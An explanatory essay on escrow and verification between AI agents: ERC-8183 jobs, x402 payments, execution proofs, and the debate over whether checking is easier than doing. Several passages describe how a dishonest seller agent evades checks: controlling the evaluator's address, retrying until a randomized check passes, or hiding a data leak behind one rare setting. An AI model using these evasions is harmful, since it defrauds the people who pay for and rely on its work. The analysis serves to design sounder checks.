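# Checkable and subjective tasks in contracts between AI agents

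## How one AI agent pays another for work

An AI agent is a software system built around a language model. The model proposes a step, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. Companies have begun to give such agents budgets, and some agents spend the money on work done by other agents. The agent that orders and pays for a job is called the buyer, and the one that does it is called the seller. Their owners may be strangers, so the buyer takes a risk if it pays in advance, and the seller takes a risk if it works before being paid.

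The traditional remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment and releases it once a stated condition is met. Between agents, a program can be that third party. An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, still has to establish that the condition has been met, and the procedure it follows is the check. Some work has a check that costs little and is rarely wrong, but a lot of paid work has no such check.

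A company's agent might contract out two jobs. In the first, the seller converts 50,000 customer records from an old database format to a new one. In the second, the seller writes a brief on whether the company should enter a foreign market. The buyer can run a script over the converted records and learn within minutes whether any are missing. No such script exists for the brief, which may read well but be wrong, and the company may not find out for years.

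### What the program holding the money can observe

Most programs that hold money for agents run on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding entries but never altering old ones, so no bank or other central party has to vouch for it. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold money and pays it out as its code specifies.

A smart contract can read only the balances and transfers on its own ledger, the time, and the messages that accounts send to it. It has no access to the seller's computer or the buyer's new database. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also note in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that the ledger establishes that a transfer occurred but holds no verifiable record of what the agents did elsewhere or why. The parties appear only as addresses, which are strings of characters that belong to whoever holds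 the matching secret key, and one person can make as many addresses as they like.

For almost any job worth hiring out, the contract depends on an outside message to pay or not to pay. The value of the arrangement depends on who sends that message and on what grounds.

### One job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for such contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. The proposal dates from 25 February 2026 and was still labelled "Draft" in November, so its details may change. Each job has a client (the buyer), a provider (the seller) and an evaluator, and each role belongs to a single address. A job is always in one of six states.

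| State | What it means | Who can move the job on |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The job exists, but the contract holds no money yet | The buyer funds it or calls it off |
| Funded | The contract holds the price | The seller submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | The seller has declared the work finished | The evaluator completes or rejects the job; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
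| Completed | The seller has the money, less any fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | The buyer has the money back | Nobody |
| Expired | The deadline passed and the buyer has the money back | Nobody |

Suppose the company's agent uses this cycle to buy the record conversion. It creates the job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. It can leave the seller unnamed until it has collected bids. Once the agent and the seller agree on a price, the agent pays the money into the contract. After that, the agent cannot withdraw the money at will, which protects a seller who has already started.

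The seller converts the records on its own machines and sends the file to the buyer outside the contract, because the contract accepts only a 32-byte reference to the work. That reference can be a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file. A hash lets the parties prove later which file the seller meant, but it doesn't show whether customer 31,407 still has the right postcode. The reference implementation that Crapis and colleagues publish accepts any 32 bytes as the reference.

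Now only the evaluator can complete the job. In the thread *ERC-8183* on the Ethereum Magicians forum, an early commenter asked why the buyer could not release the money itself, which would be quicker when there is no dispute. The reply was that the buyer can, provided it is also the evaluator.

The deadline keeps money from sitting in the contract forever. It also puts the cost of a silent evaluator on the seller. If the evaluator goes offline after the seller has delivered 50,000 flawless records, anyone can trigger the refund once the deadline passes, and the seller has worked for nothing. (In the reference code the evaluator can still complete the job after the deadline, as long as nobody has claimed the refund first. A late verdict is a race.)

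The reference code lets the contract's operator set a percentage fee for the evaluator, which the contract pays only on completion. An evaluator who relies on that fee earns something for each acceptance and nothing for a rejection, however much work the rejection took. This is a poor incentive for the evaluator, on whom everything else depends, and an operator would do better to pay evaluators some other way.

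### Who may be the evaluator

Anything with a blockchain address can judge whether the work is acceptable. Crapis and colleagues explicitly allow the buyer or another smart contract to do so, such as one that verifies a zero-knowledge proof (a mathematical certificate that a computation ran correctly, which a program can check without seeing the underlying data). MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce*, a trade-press report of March 2026, adds an AI system that compares a piece of writing or a design with the original request and, for expensive jobs, a group of people who must sign jointly.

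A smart contract makes a good evaluator when the work consists of ledger entries. In one example from Crapis and colleagues, a buyer hires an agent to swap one digital currency for another. An add-on contract blocks submission until the seller has deposited the new currency, and passes the deposit to the buyer on completion. The contract can count those coins, but for the customer records, a program outside the ledger has to run the comparison and send in its verdict, which the contract accepts without checking. For the market brief, the evaluator would be a language model, a person or the buyer.

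The draft contains no rule for how an evaluator should judge work. This is deliberate, because any prescribed method would suit only a few kinds of work, but it leaves the hard part to whoever builds on the standard. A developer posting as clawplaza in the *ERC-8183* thread had run a similar system since December 2025 and reported that the real complexity is in the evaluator. Building a reliable one for research, creative work and analysis had taken "significant iteration". The developer asked whether the standard would offer guidance.

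The developers of ThoughtProof, a product that has several language models vote on a piece of work, offered their own answer in the thread and supported it with a small test. Three models from different companies agreed on 49 of 50 clear-cut cases and disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline ones. The developers wrote the borderline cases themselves and acknowledged that the sample was small. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models can make the same mistake.

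Other commenters objected that none of this is specific to AI. One pointed out that credit card companies already do escrow, and another that the cycle would work the same way with people in all three roles. They are right about the mechanism. The contract moves money when the correct address sends the correct message, whether a person or an AI agent controls that address.

### One party behind two addresses

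However good the method of checking, a seller can defraud the buyer by also controlling the evaluator's address. A participant writing as agenttech raised this case later in the *ERC-8183* thread, passing on a description by Pablo, of the trust-scoring service RNWY. The seller submits a meaningless reference, uses the evaluator's address to mark the job complete, and collects the payment, while the buyer receives nothing. The ledger shows an ordinary completed job. Because Crapis and colleagues recommend that reputation systems count completion in the seller's favour, the fraud may even improve the seller's record.

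The buyer names the evaluator when it creates the job, so the trick works only if the buyer accepts an evaluator it knows little about, perhaps one the seller recommended. This could easily happen among agents that have never dealt with each other.

A buyer can also act as the evaluator, using the same address, and can then take delivery of the converted records, reject them and collect the refund. The seller cannot appeal within the protocol. Crapis and colleagues state that a malicious evaluator can decide arbitrarily, that rejection and expiry are final, and that the draft includes no dispute resolution. For valuable jobs, they suggest relying on reputation or on deposits that a dishonest evaluator would lose.

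A contract can block a job if the seller and the evaluator have the same address, but it cannot detect one person using two addresses. Bakugo32, a developer in the *ERC-8183* thread, therefore draws the evaluator at random from a pool of accounts that have each paid a deposit. A cheating seller would have to join the pool, wait out a warm-up period of about 24 hours and then be drawn to evaluate its own job.

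This makes cheating more expensive without ruling it out. In Bakugo32's design, a larger deposit raises the chance of selection. If the chance is proportional to the deposit, a seller with a tenth of the pool's deposits would judge about one in ten of its own jobs. A buyer can also enter the pool under a second address, with the same odds, although Bakugo32 considers the problem of buyers acting as evaluators solved because the buyer no longer chooses the evaluator. The design was still running on a test network at the time, and the developers had just assigned a job to their first outside evaluator.

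### Paying per request

Many payments by agents involve no escrow. The best-known system for such payments is x402, a set of rules for paying over the web that began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, announced on 2 April that it was taking over the protocol through a new x402 Foundation, which it says began operating on 14 July with 40 members. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites x402's own figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. This figure does not measure how many buyers got what they wanted.

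The exchange is short:

1. An agent asks a server for something, say a table of import tariffs.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms: how much, in which currency, to which address.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and supplies the table.

Most servers use a facilitator, a service that verifies the signed payment and submits it to the blockchain. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the facilitator does not hold funds. The money goes directly from buyer to seller, so no one holds it while the goods are examined.

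Completion in x402 therefore means the ledger has recorded a transfer. Zhang and colleagues describe the link between payment and service as weak, because a seller can hold a valid payment for a missing, partial or wrong result. This hardly matters for a one-cent table of tariffs, since the buyer can write off the cent and try another server. A buyer who paid for the whole market brief this way would have a receipt but no claim against the seller.

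A seller can also deliver a service without being paid. Jiang and colleagues modelled four payment protocols in a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a bad outcome, then reproduced some of the failures in code. In one mode of x402, the buyer signs vouchers that the seller redeems later in a batch. The researchers had a server accept a valid voucher and deliver the service, then withdrew the buyer's balance before the server redeemed the voucher, so the claim failed. In a test of the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a similar pay-per-request system, the server accepted the payment but returned an error instead of the goods, and a simple retry paid a second time. These were local tests, and two of the three x402 implementations they examined had extra safeguards that blocked the voucher failure. Better bookkeeping can fix both faults, but it can't establish whether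 the goods were any good.

A pilot from October 2026 involved payments much like those for the market brief. According to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase* (2026), a marketing agency gave an agent a sample assignment to prepare the launch of a protein bar. The agent made nine x402 payments to buy social-media research from one provider and eight campaign images from another. The merchant verified the agent's signed voucher before delivering, but The Block doesn't describe anyone verifying the research. Months earlier, a developer in the *ERC-8183* thread had complained that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work." His description fits the pilot, though he was selling software to evaluate such work.

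The basic x402 exchange has this gap, but builders can add escrow on top. Fortytwo's *x402escrow integration guide* describes a contract in which the service operator uses the buyer's signed authorization to lock the money instead of collecting it at once. Crapis and colleagues include an optional extension that lets an agent fund an ERC-8183 job with the kind of signed message x402 uses. If the buyer of the brief finds an evaluator able to give a verdict, it can then withhold payment until the verdict arrives.

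## What makes a task checkable

An evaluator can always produce some verdict, if only by tossing a coin. The buyer and the seller need a verdict that costs little, is usually right and would come out the same if somebody else looked. A task is checkable when a repeatable procedure can judge the result at a cost that is small beside the price of the job, and seldom gets it wrong. How close a job comes to this depends on five quantities. (They overlap with a list by the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose interest was in which tasks AI models learn most easily.)

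### Five quantities

The cost of a check matters relative to the price of the work. A $5 check adds 1% to the cost of a $500 job, but it isn't worth running on a one-cent table of tariffs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, points out that small routine jobs may not be worth a contract, because negotiation and verification can cost more than the task is worth. Some checks also take time to set up. Writing a script to compare two databases may take an hour, which is a lot for one job but very little per job if the script is reused for a thousand similar ones.

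A check can go wrong in two directions. A false accept passes bad work, at the buyer's expense, and a false reject fails good work, mostly at the seller's. Call the share of bad work that passes α and the share of good work that fails β. Neither rate tells the buyer how much of the work it accepts is bad, because that also depends on the sellers. If a share q of all deliveries is bad, then

bad share of accepted work = qα / (qα + (1 − q)(1 − β))

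Suppose a check passes 30% of bad work and fails 10% of good work. If 20% of the work sellers deliver is bad, about 8% of the accepted work will be bad. If 60% is bad, that share rises to a third. The same check may therefore no longer protect a buyer that moves from known suppliers to strangers identified only by blockchain addresses.

Feedback delay is the time between the delivery of work and the point when its quality becomes clear. If an escrow contract expires on Friday and a perfect check can't be run until next year, the evaluator has to decide without it, on weaker evidence.

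The last quantity is repeatability, or how often a third party who repeats the check on the same work gets the same answer. A repeatable check can still be inaccurate. A script that only counts rows will return 50,000 every time, even if every postcode is wrong. When most work passes, graders can also agree often by chance. Two graders who each accept 90% of jobs at random will agree 82% of the time. One verification method that Tomašev and colleagues describe has several agents vote on a result and rewards those in the majority. This rewards agents for predicting one another's votes, which helps only if each expects the others to vote for the truth.

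All five quantities depend on the check as well as the task, and a buyer can often improve one at the expense of another. If the buyer inspects 300 of the 50,000 converted records at random, it has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one record in a hundred. If only five records are bad, the chance of finding any of them is about 3%. A script can read all 50,000 for almost nothing, so the buyer has to choose between coverage and cost only if a person does the reading.

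### Matters of taste and matters of fact

A task can be hard to check without being subjective, though people often call both kinds subjective. Whether a program contains a flaw that an attacker could use is a matter of fact, even if establishing it is expensive, slow or uncertain. An evaluator can get closer to the answer by spending more money or finding a better expert. A subjective task depends on somebody's preference, so no procedure independent of that person can settle it. If a baker orders a logo, for example, experts can't determine whether she likes it without asking her.

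Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and subjectivity as separate characteristics of a task. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome, ranging from mathematical proofs at the easy end to open-ended research at the hard end. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Their example is a request for a "compelling logo", which typically needs a person to specify what they value and then give several rounds of feedback. They are right to separate the two, because equally subjective tasks can take very different amounts of time to check. A baker can judge a logo for her shop in ten seconds, but the subject of a ghostwritten memoir needs a week to read it.

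However, Tomašev and colleagues blur the distinction by proposing the same remedies for tasks that are too subjective and tasks that are too costly to verify. In both cases, the buyer would split the task further, and unresolved disputes would go to a panel of human experts or AI agents. A panel can investigate whether an audit missed a flaw, but for the logo it can only say whether the designer followed the instructions and what the panellists like. They do acknowledge that people can disagree about subjective work even when they have a precise rubric (a written list of scoring criteria).

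The wording of the contract can change a job from subjective to checkable, or the reverse. If "compelling" means that the baker likes the logo, her judgment settles the question. If it means that passers-by remember the logo a day later, a survey could test it. Under the first definition, she can give a verdict immediately and with little effort, and it is as accurate as any verdict could be. But nobody else can reproduce it, so she can easily lie if she is also the evaluator.

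### What an outsider can establish

Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they could prove it to whoever enforces the contract, usually a court. *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, gives the example of a company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology. The parties may be unable to specify the invention in advance. Once it exists, they may be unable to verify how good it is or how much it adds to profits.

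The Academy credits Oliver Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore with the theory of incomplete contracts. Hart illustrates it with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms can agree on the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years ahead, but events neither foresaw will still occur.

A check can fail because nobody wrote down the condition, even when the evidence is perfect. Suppose the old customer database holds two entries for the same person, and the contract doesn't cover duplicates. The seller merges them, and the buyer's script reports a missing record. Both sides can see exactly what happened, but they never agreed on whether duplicates should be merged.

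The market brief has the opposite problem. If it leaves out the largest competitor in the country, the buyer notices and the seller knows, so the omission is observable. The escrow contract, however, cannot establish it. Naming an experienced analyst as evaluator would make the omission verifiable, though it would take up the analyst's time. If the parties make the buyer the evaluator instead, the buyer's observation is enough to decide the payment, but nothing stops the buyer from misreporting it. Repeatability therefore matters as well as accuracy, because a seller who loses has some protection against a dishonest verdict if a third party can repeat the check on the same evidence.

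### Proof that the work took place

Some developers try to replace the evaluator's judgement with cryptographic evidence. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose an escrow system that releases the money when the seller proves that it carried out the task. The proof is a bundle:

- receipts made with TLSNotary, a protocol that lets an agent prove what it exchanged with a website over an encrypted connection
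- a report from a hardware enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, confirming that the agent's program ran inside it
- a signed token containing hashes of the inputs and outputs, which ties them to a particular agent

A group of validators checks the receipts, a fingerprint of the whole bundle goes onto the ledger, and the escrow contract pays.

For the market brief, such a bundle could show that the seller queried a trade database, received certain figures and passed them to a language model. The seller could then no longer bill for searches it never ran. But the bundle would be equally valid if the model read thousands as millions. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge in their plans for future work that pass-or-fail proofs might miss partial failures and that "lazy" or "hallucinated" outputs might get past the technical checks. They intend to add models that compare the output with the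 original request, but those models would be judging quality and would have error rates of their own.

TessPay matches the effort of checking to the value of the transaction. Below $10 it may accept a simple receipt, between $10 and $1,000 it requires the full proof, and above $1,000 it also requires several independent witnesses or an enclave report. The additional witnesses only reduce doubt about whether the steps took place, because they don't read the work itself. The buyer of a $5,000 brief would get stronger evidence that the searches happened, but that was probably not its main concern.

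In other jobs the steps are nearly all the buyer wants. One use Goenka and colleagues describe is an agent that manages an investment portfolio. Receipts can show that it placed the approved trades within the agreed limits, which is enough for a buyer who wanted only those trades. If the buyer also relied on the agent to draw up a wise plan, the receipts cannot show whether the plan was wise. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes certifying what an agent is able to do, but this would not show that the plan was wise either, because a capable seller can still deliver careless work.

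### When the buyer finds out

Economists also sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates Nelson's distinction from 1970 between search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, and experience qualities, which the buyer cannot. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) adds credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

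The standard example is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the owner can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part, and perhaps not even whether the mechanic fitted one.

With escrow, some agent services behave in practice like search goods. The buyer of the record conversion can't inspect the new file before ordering it, because it doesn't exist yet, but can inspect it before escrow releases the payment. A table of tariffs bought through x402 is an experience good, since the buyer pays before seeing it. According to Nelson, consumers control experience qualities mainly by deciding whether to buy again. That should work well for an agent that buys a thousand such tables a day and loses a cent on each bad one, but less well if a bad seller can return the next day under a new address.

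The market brief is a credence good. If the company follows advice to stay out of the country, it never learns what would have happened there. If it enters and loses money, the brief may have been wrong, but the loss could also have come from a currency collapse or a useless local manager.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the kind of fraud to expect depends on what the customer can verify. If a customer pays only when the car runs but can't see the repair, the mechanic is tempted to make a small adjustment and bill for a big job. If she asks for the old parts back, she can verify the repair but may still not know whether she needed it, so the mechanic is tempted to sell her an unnecessary one. TessPay's receipts similarly prove that work was done without showing that it was needed. A research agent that charges by the query can prove that it made 400 queries even if 40 would have been enough.

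Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that competition can keep experts honest in this model if three conditions hold: the customers are alike, it is much cheaper to have one expert do both the diagnosis and the treatment, and either the service is verifiable or the expert is liable for an inadequate one. Receipts for each step could help meet the last condition. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in experts' ability and the effort they put into diagnosis. These matter most for the brief, where the buyer's most likely problem is a seller that ran every search it billed for but understood the results badly.

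### Four hard cases

A legal translation is mostly hard to check. A program can confirm that the translation keeps every date, sum and party's name. Deciding whether a clause has the same legal effect in both languages takes a lawyer who reads both, and a careful comparison may take much of the time the translation took. A mistranslated term can go unnoticed unless the parties go to court. Buyers can check the translator instead, and one option Tomašev and colleagues mention is to look for a credential in legal translation from a reputable body.

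A buyer can check a one-year forecast easily, accurately and repeatably if the question is clearly worded, but only after a year. Even then, a single outcome is little evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%. One agent forecasts 60% and another 90%, and the buyer scores each by the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first agent's average score is 0.24 and the second's is 0.33. Yet the second agent scores better whenever the event happens, so a buyer that rewards the better score on one question will reward the worse forecaster 60% of the time. Across a hundred independent questions like this one, the better forecaster would almost always have the better average score, so a buyer needs a long series of forecasts to judge forecasters reliably.

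Whether a security audit can be checked depends on its result. If the auditor reports a flaw, the buyer can try to reproduce it. A report of no flaws looks the same whether the auditor worked for a week or did nothing. Execution proofs are more useful here than for the market brief because they can show that the agreed tests ran, though not that they were the right tests. A year without a break-in doesn't confirm the report either, since it may only mean that nobody tried to break in.

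Someone who buys a summary of a 900-page file wants to avoid reading the whole file. If the seller gives page references, the buyer can trace each statement to its source and catch inventions with fairly little work. Omissions have no references to trace, so finding them requires somebody to read the file, which takes about as much work as the buyer wanted to avoid. Checking only the references therefore gives a low rate of false accepts for invented statements and a high rate for missing facts. Which missing facts matter depends on what the buyer wants the summary for, so part of the job is a matter of preference.

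### Most jobs are mixtures

Nelson wrote about the qualities of a brand, and one product can have qualities of both kinds. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economists' work, also recommends applying the terms to attributes instead of whole goods. This approach suits agent services too, since even the two example jobs each have some parts that are checkable and others that are subjective. The table shows roughly where each job falls on the five quantities, based on judgement, not measurement.

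| Quantity | Converting 50,000 records | Brief on entering a foreign market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check relative to the price | Tiny, once someone has written the script | High; a thorough review could approach the price of the brief |
| False accepts | Rare for missing or altered values; likelier where the meaning of an old code was unclear | Frequent if the evaluator reads only the brief, because a wrong argument can be as fluent as a right one |
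| False rejects | Rare; mostly legitimate changes, such as merged duplicates | Likely when the evaluator simply disagrees with the recommendation |
| Feedback delay | Minutes | Hours for the cited facts; years for the recommendation, or for ever if the company stays out |
| Repeatability | The same script and files give the same answer | Two competent analysts may well disagree |

Almost all of the conversion is checkable, but the interpretation of the old data is harder to check. For example, if the old system stored customer status as a number from 1 to 4 and nobody remembers whether 3 meant "lapsed" or "cancelled", a script can confirm that every 3 became "lapsed" but not that 3 originally meant "lapsed".

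A program can compare the brief's forty tariff rates with the official schedule and confirm that the cited documents exist. It is hard to check whether the seller overlooked a competitor. Whether the likely profit justifies the risk depends partly on how much the company's owners are willing to lose, which is a matter of preference. If the contract releases the money once the forty rates match, the company could pay in full for a brief that makes a disastrous recommendation.

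## Whether checking is easier than doing

A company could avoid paying for a disastrous brief if somebody checked all of it, and this would be practical if checking took much less effort than writing. Many people who work with AI believe that it usually does. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable when verifying a solution is far easier than generating it. The belief that judging a result takes less effort or skill than producing it is known as the verification-generation asymmetry. As a case for escrow between agents, it goes like this:

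1. Some procedure separates good results from bad ones.
2. The procedure takes less effort than the job.
3. "Less effort than the job" also means little money beside the price.
4. The procedure still works when the seller wants bad work to pass.
5. So a buyer can hire a seller it doesn't trust, check the result and pay only for good work.

Most of the evidence for the asymmetry concerns the first two premises, but the conclusion also needs the third and fourth.

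### Where the claim is exact

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than doing. It counts a procedure as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness, meaning a piece of evidence that an efficient procedure can check. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory* give the standard example, which is whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. The witness is a list of settings no longer than the formula, and evaluating the formula with those settings is quick. Finding the settings may mean trying all 2ⁿ combinations of n variables, unless there is a better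 method.

Suppose a buyer hires an agent to draw up a staff rota that involves 60 yes-or-no choices and a page of rules. There are about 10¹⁸ possible rotas, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 36 years. To check the rota the agent delivers, the buyer compares its 60 choices with the rules.

In practice, programs solve many large problems of this kind by taking shortcuts, and nobody has proved that an efficient method for all of them is impossible. Whether such a method exists is the question of whether P, the class of questions that an efficient procedure can answer without a witness, equals NP. A post of 10 June on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the field as lacking even a viable approach to this question. The buyer of the rota doesn't need the answer, because it can check the rota quickly however hard the seller's job is.

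Factoring shows the same pattern. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try each prime in turn, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, Cook notes, the check still takes a split second while finding the factors is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference. He also mentions differential equations, which may take guesswork to solve, though anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

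Membership in NP guarantees a quick check only for a "yes" answer. If the seller reports that no rota satisfies the rules, it has no rota for the buyer to check, and nobody knows of a kind of short proof that would work in every such case. The buyer is in much the same position as someone who receives a security audit that found no flaws.

### Checking a matrix product

Checking can also take much less computation than doing when the job is routine. Multiplying two matrices (square grids of numbers) is a standard calculation, and the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for n-by-n matrices. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with far fewer. Suppose the buyer supplies matrices A and B, and the seller returns a matrix C that it claims is their product.

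1. The evaluator tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if the two final columns are the same.

Multiplying a grid by a column takes only n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n².

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the seller instead delivers a grid with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If the coins give r = (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). The seller's grid times r is (41, 94), so the evaluator rejects it. If the coins give r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the evaluator misses the error. Two of the four possible columns expose the error.

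The chance of missing an error is at most one half, however large the grids are. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of D times r is zero. Entry i is d × rⱼ plus a sum that doesn't involve rⱼ. Suppose we toss the coin for rⱼ last. The two possible values of entry i then differ by d, so at most one is zero, and the check catches the error at least half the time.

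The check never rejects a correct grid. If the evaluator repeats it k times with new coin flips each time, the chance of accepting a wrong grid is at most 1/2ᵏ. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the check take six billion, or 0.6% as many, and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong grid.

A random sample of entries, like the sample of customer records, would usually miss a few wrong ones. Each round of Freivalds' check mixes every entry of the grid into the result, so repeated rounds will almost certainly catch even a single wrong number.

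The bound also holds against a seller who chooses the error to evade the check, provided it can't predict the coin tosses. A seller who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught. The evaluator should therefore toss the coins only after the seller has committed to a grid, for example by submitting its hash. The evaluator should also limit resubmissions, because with one round per attempt, a seller allowed ten attempts has up to a 99.9% chance of getting a wrong grid accepted.

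### From sudoku to diets

For most paid work, no theorem establishes whether checking is easier than doing. Jason Wei's post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) places everyday tasks on a spectrum. At one end are tasks that are much quicker to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku. Wei also includes questions that take hundreds of web pages to answer, because a search can quickly confirm whether a proposed answer fits. In the middle are tasks where checking takes about as long as doing, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or writing a data-processing program, which someone else must read closely to know that it works. At the other end, checking takes longer than doing. Fact-checking an essay can take more time than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people.

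One of his examples is harder to check than he suggests. He says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that a photo appears after uploading it, but not whether a stranger could read everybody's private messages.

A task's place on the scale also depends on what the evaluator looks at. Reading the seller's conversion program line by line would be near the middle, while comparing the converted records with the originals is near the sudoku end. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem, and with a good set of tests, the evaluator doesn't have to read the code. For "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps but doesn't cover everyone. As with the comparison script, though, the preparation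 saves work only if it is reused. A buyer who needs only one answer would have to solve the problem to write the key.

Wei then lists five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on. Wei did not write them for contracts, and a contract needs only some of them.

| Condition | Whether a single payment depends on it |
|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Yes, unless the parties name a person whose preference decides |
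| Fast: a check takes seconds | No; an hour is fine if the deadline allows it |
| Scalable: a check can handle many solutions at once | No, though it matters to an evaluator with thousands of jobs |
| Low noise: the verdict closely tracks quality | Yes; each error costs the buyer or the seller the price of the job |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions | Only if the contract pays more for better work |

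None of the five involves a seller trying to deceive the evaluator. A check can track quality closely across ordinary attempts and still fail on work designed to pass it. For instance, essay length may be a fair sign of effort until writers learn they are paid for length.

### Wentworth's objection

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that checking is easier than doing in general in his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks the intuition comes from problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so these problems don't show that checking is easier for problems in general. His counterexample is that it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

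Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered with everyday cases. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort the fraud took, and he can tell that software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. He also thought the halting example depended on borderline cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, a buyer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

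A buyer with an escrow contract can also send back a program when it can't tell whether the program halts. But if the program does halt and the seller did honest work, this is a false reject. The rejection is fair only if the contract required from the start that the result be easy to check.

Wentworth replied that the real difficulty comes from having an adversary, because a check has to handle any input the adversary might choose. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, almost nobody would feel competent to review. He added that people mostly outsource work that is easy to verify, so their everyday experience is a biased sample of tasks.

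Christiano pointed out that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He granted that tractable fraud has only a "meaningful probability of being caught", but said this is enough for delegating work to AI. That may be true of a company's own AI system, which the company can investigate and change after one bad result. It's less reassuring when the seller is on a blockchain and, if caught, loses one payment and comes back under a new address.

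Other commenters in the thread questioned what "verify" means. One defended the theory, arguing that checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question can't be harder than answering it if the checker may choose any valid method, because the checker can always answer the question itself. In a contract, the evaluator can redo the job and compare the results. This limits the work needed to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers. It doesn't work for the market brief, because a second analyst would write a different brief, and the difference wouldn't show which one was wrong.

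Another commenter said that verifying normally means checking a proof that comes with the solution, and that Wentworth's program came without one. For example, a seller can easily multiply two primes together, but a buyer who receives only the result may have to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes, which is very hard if the number is large. If the seller also hands over the primes, the check is easy. The seller already has them from doing the work, so the buyer should ask for them.

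Evidence of this kind isn't available for everything. A commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and used the example of choosing the fridge that is best for you by your own long-term values. Nobody can write those values down as a formula for a program to evaluate. Wentworth wrote the post to explain how far his views differ from Christiano's, and he traces most of the difference to whether checking is easier than doing. If verifying solutions is generally easy, he writes, then delegation is viable in some deep, general sense.

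### When one hidden fault is enough

Christiano and Wentworth agreed that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. Christiano said this is because an attacker can concentrate on one place, while the defender has to cover everything.

Suppose a program has 40 on-off settings and a dishonest seller makes it leak data under exactly one combination. Writing that condition takes the seller a minute. An evaluator who tests a million of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the leak. This kind of concealment doesn't work in a customer record, because the script can read the record directly, whereas the buyer of a program cares about how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

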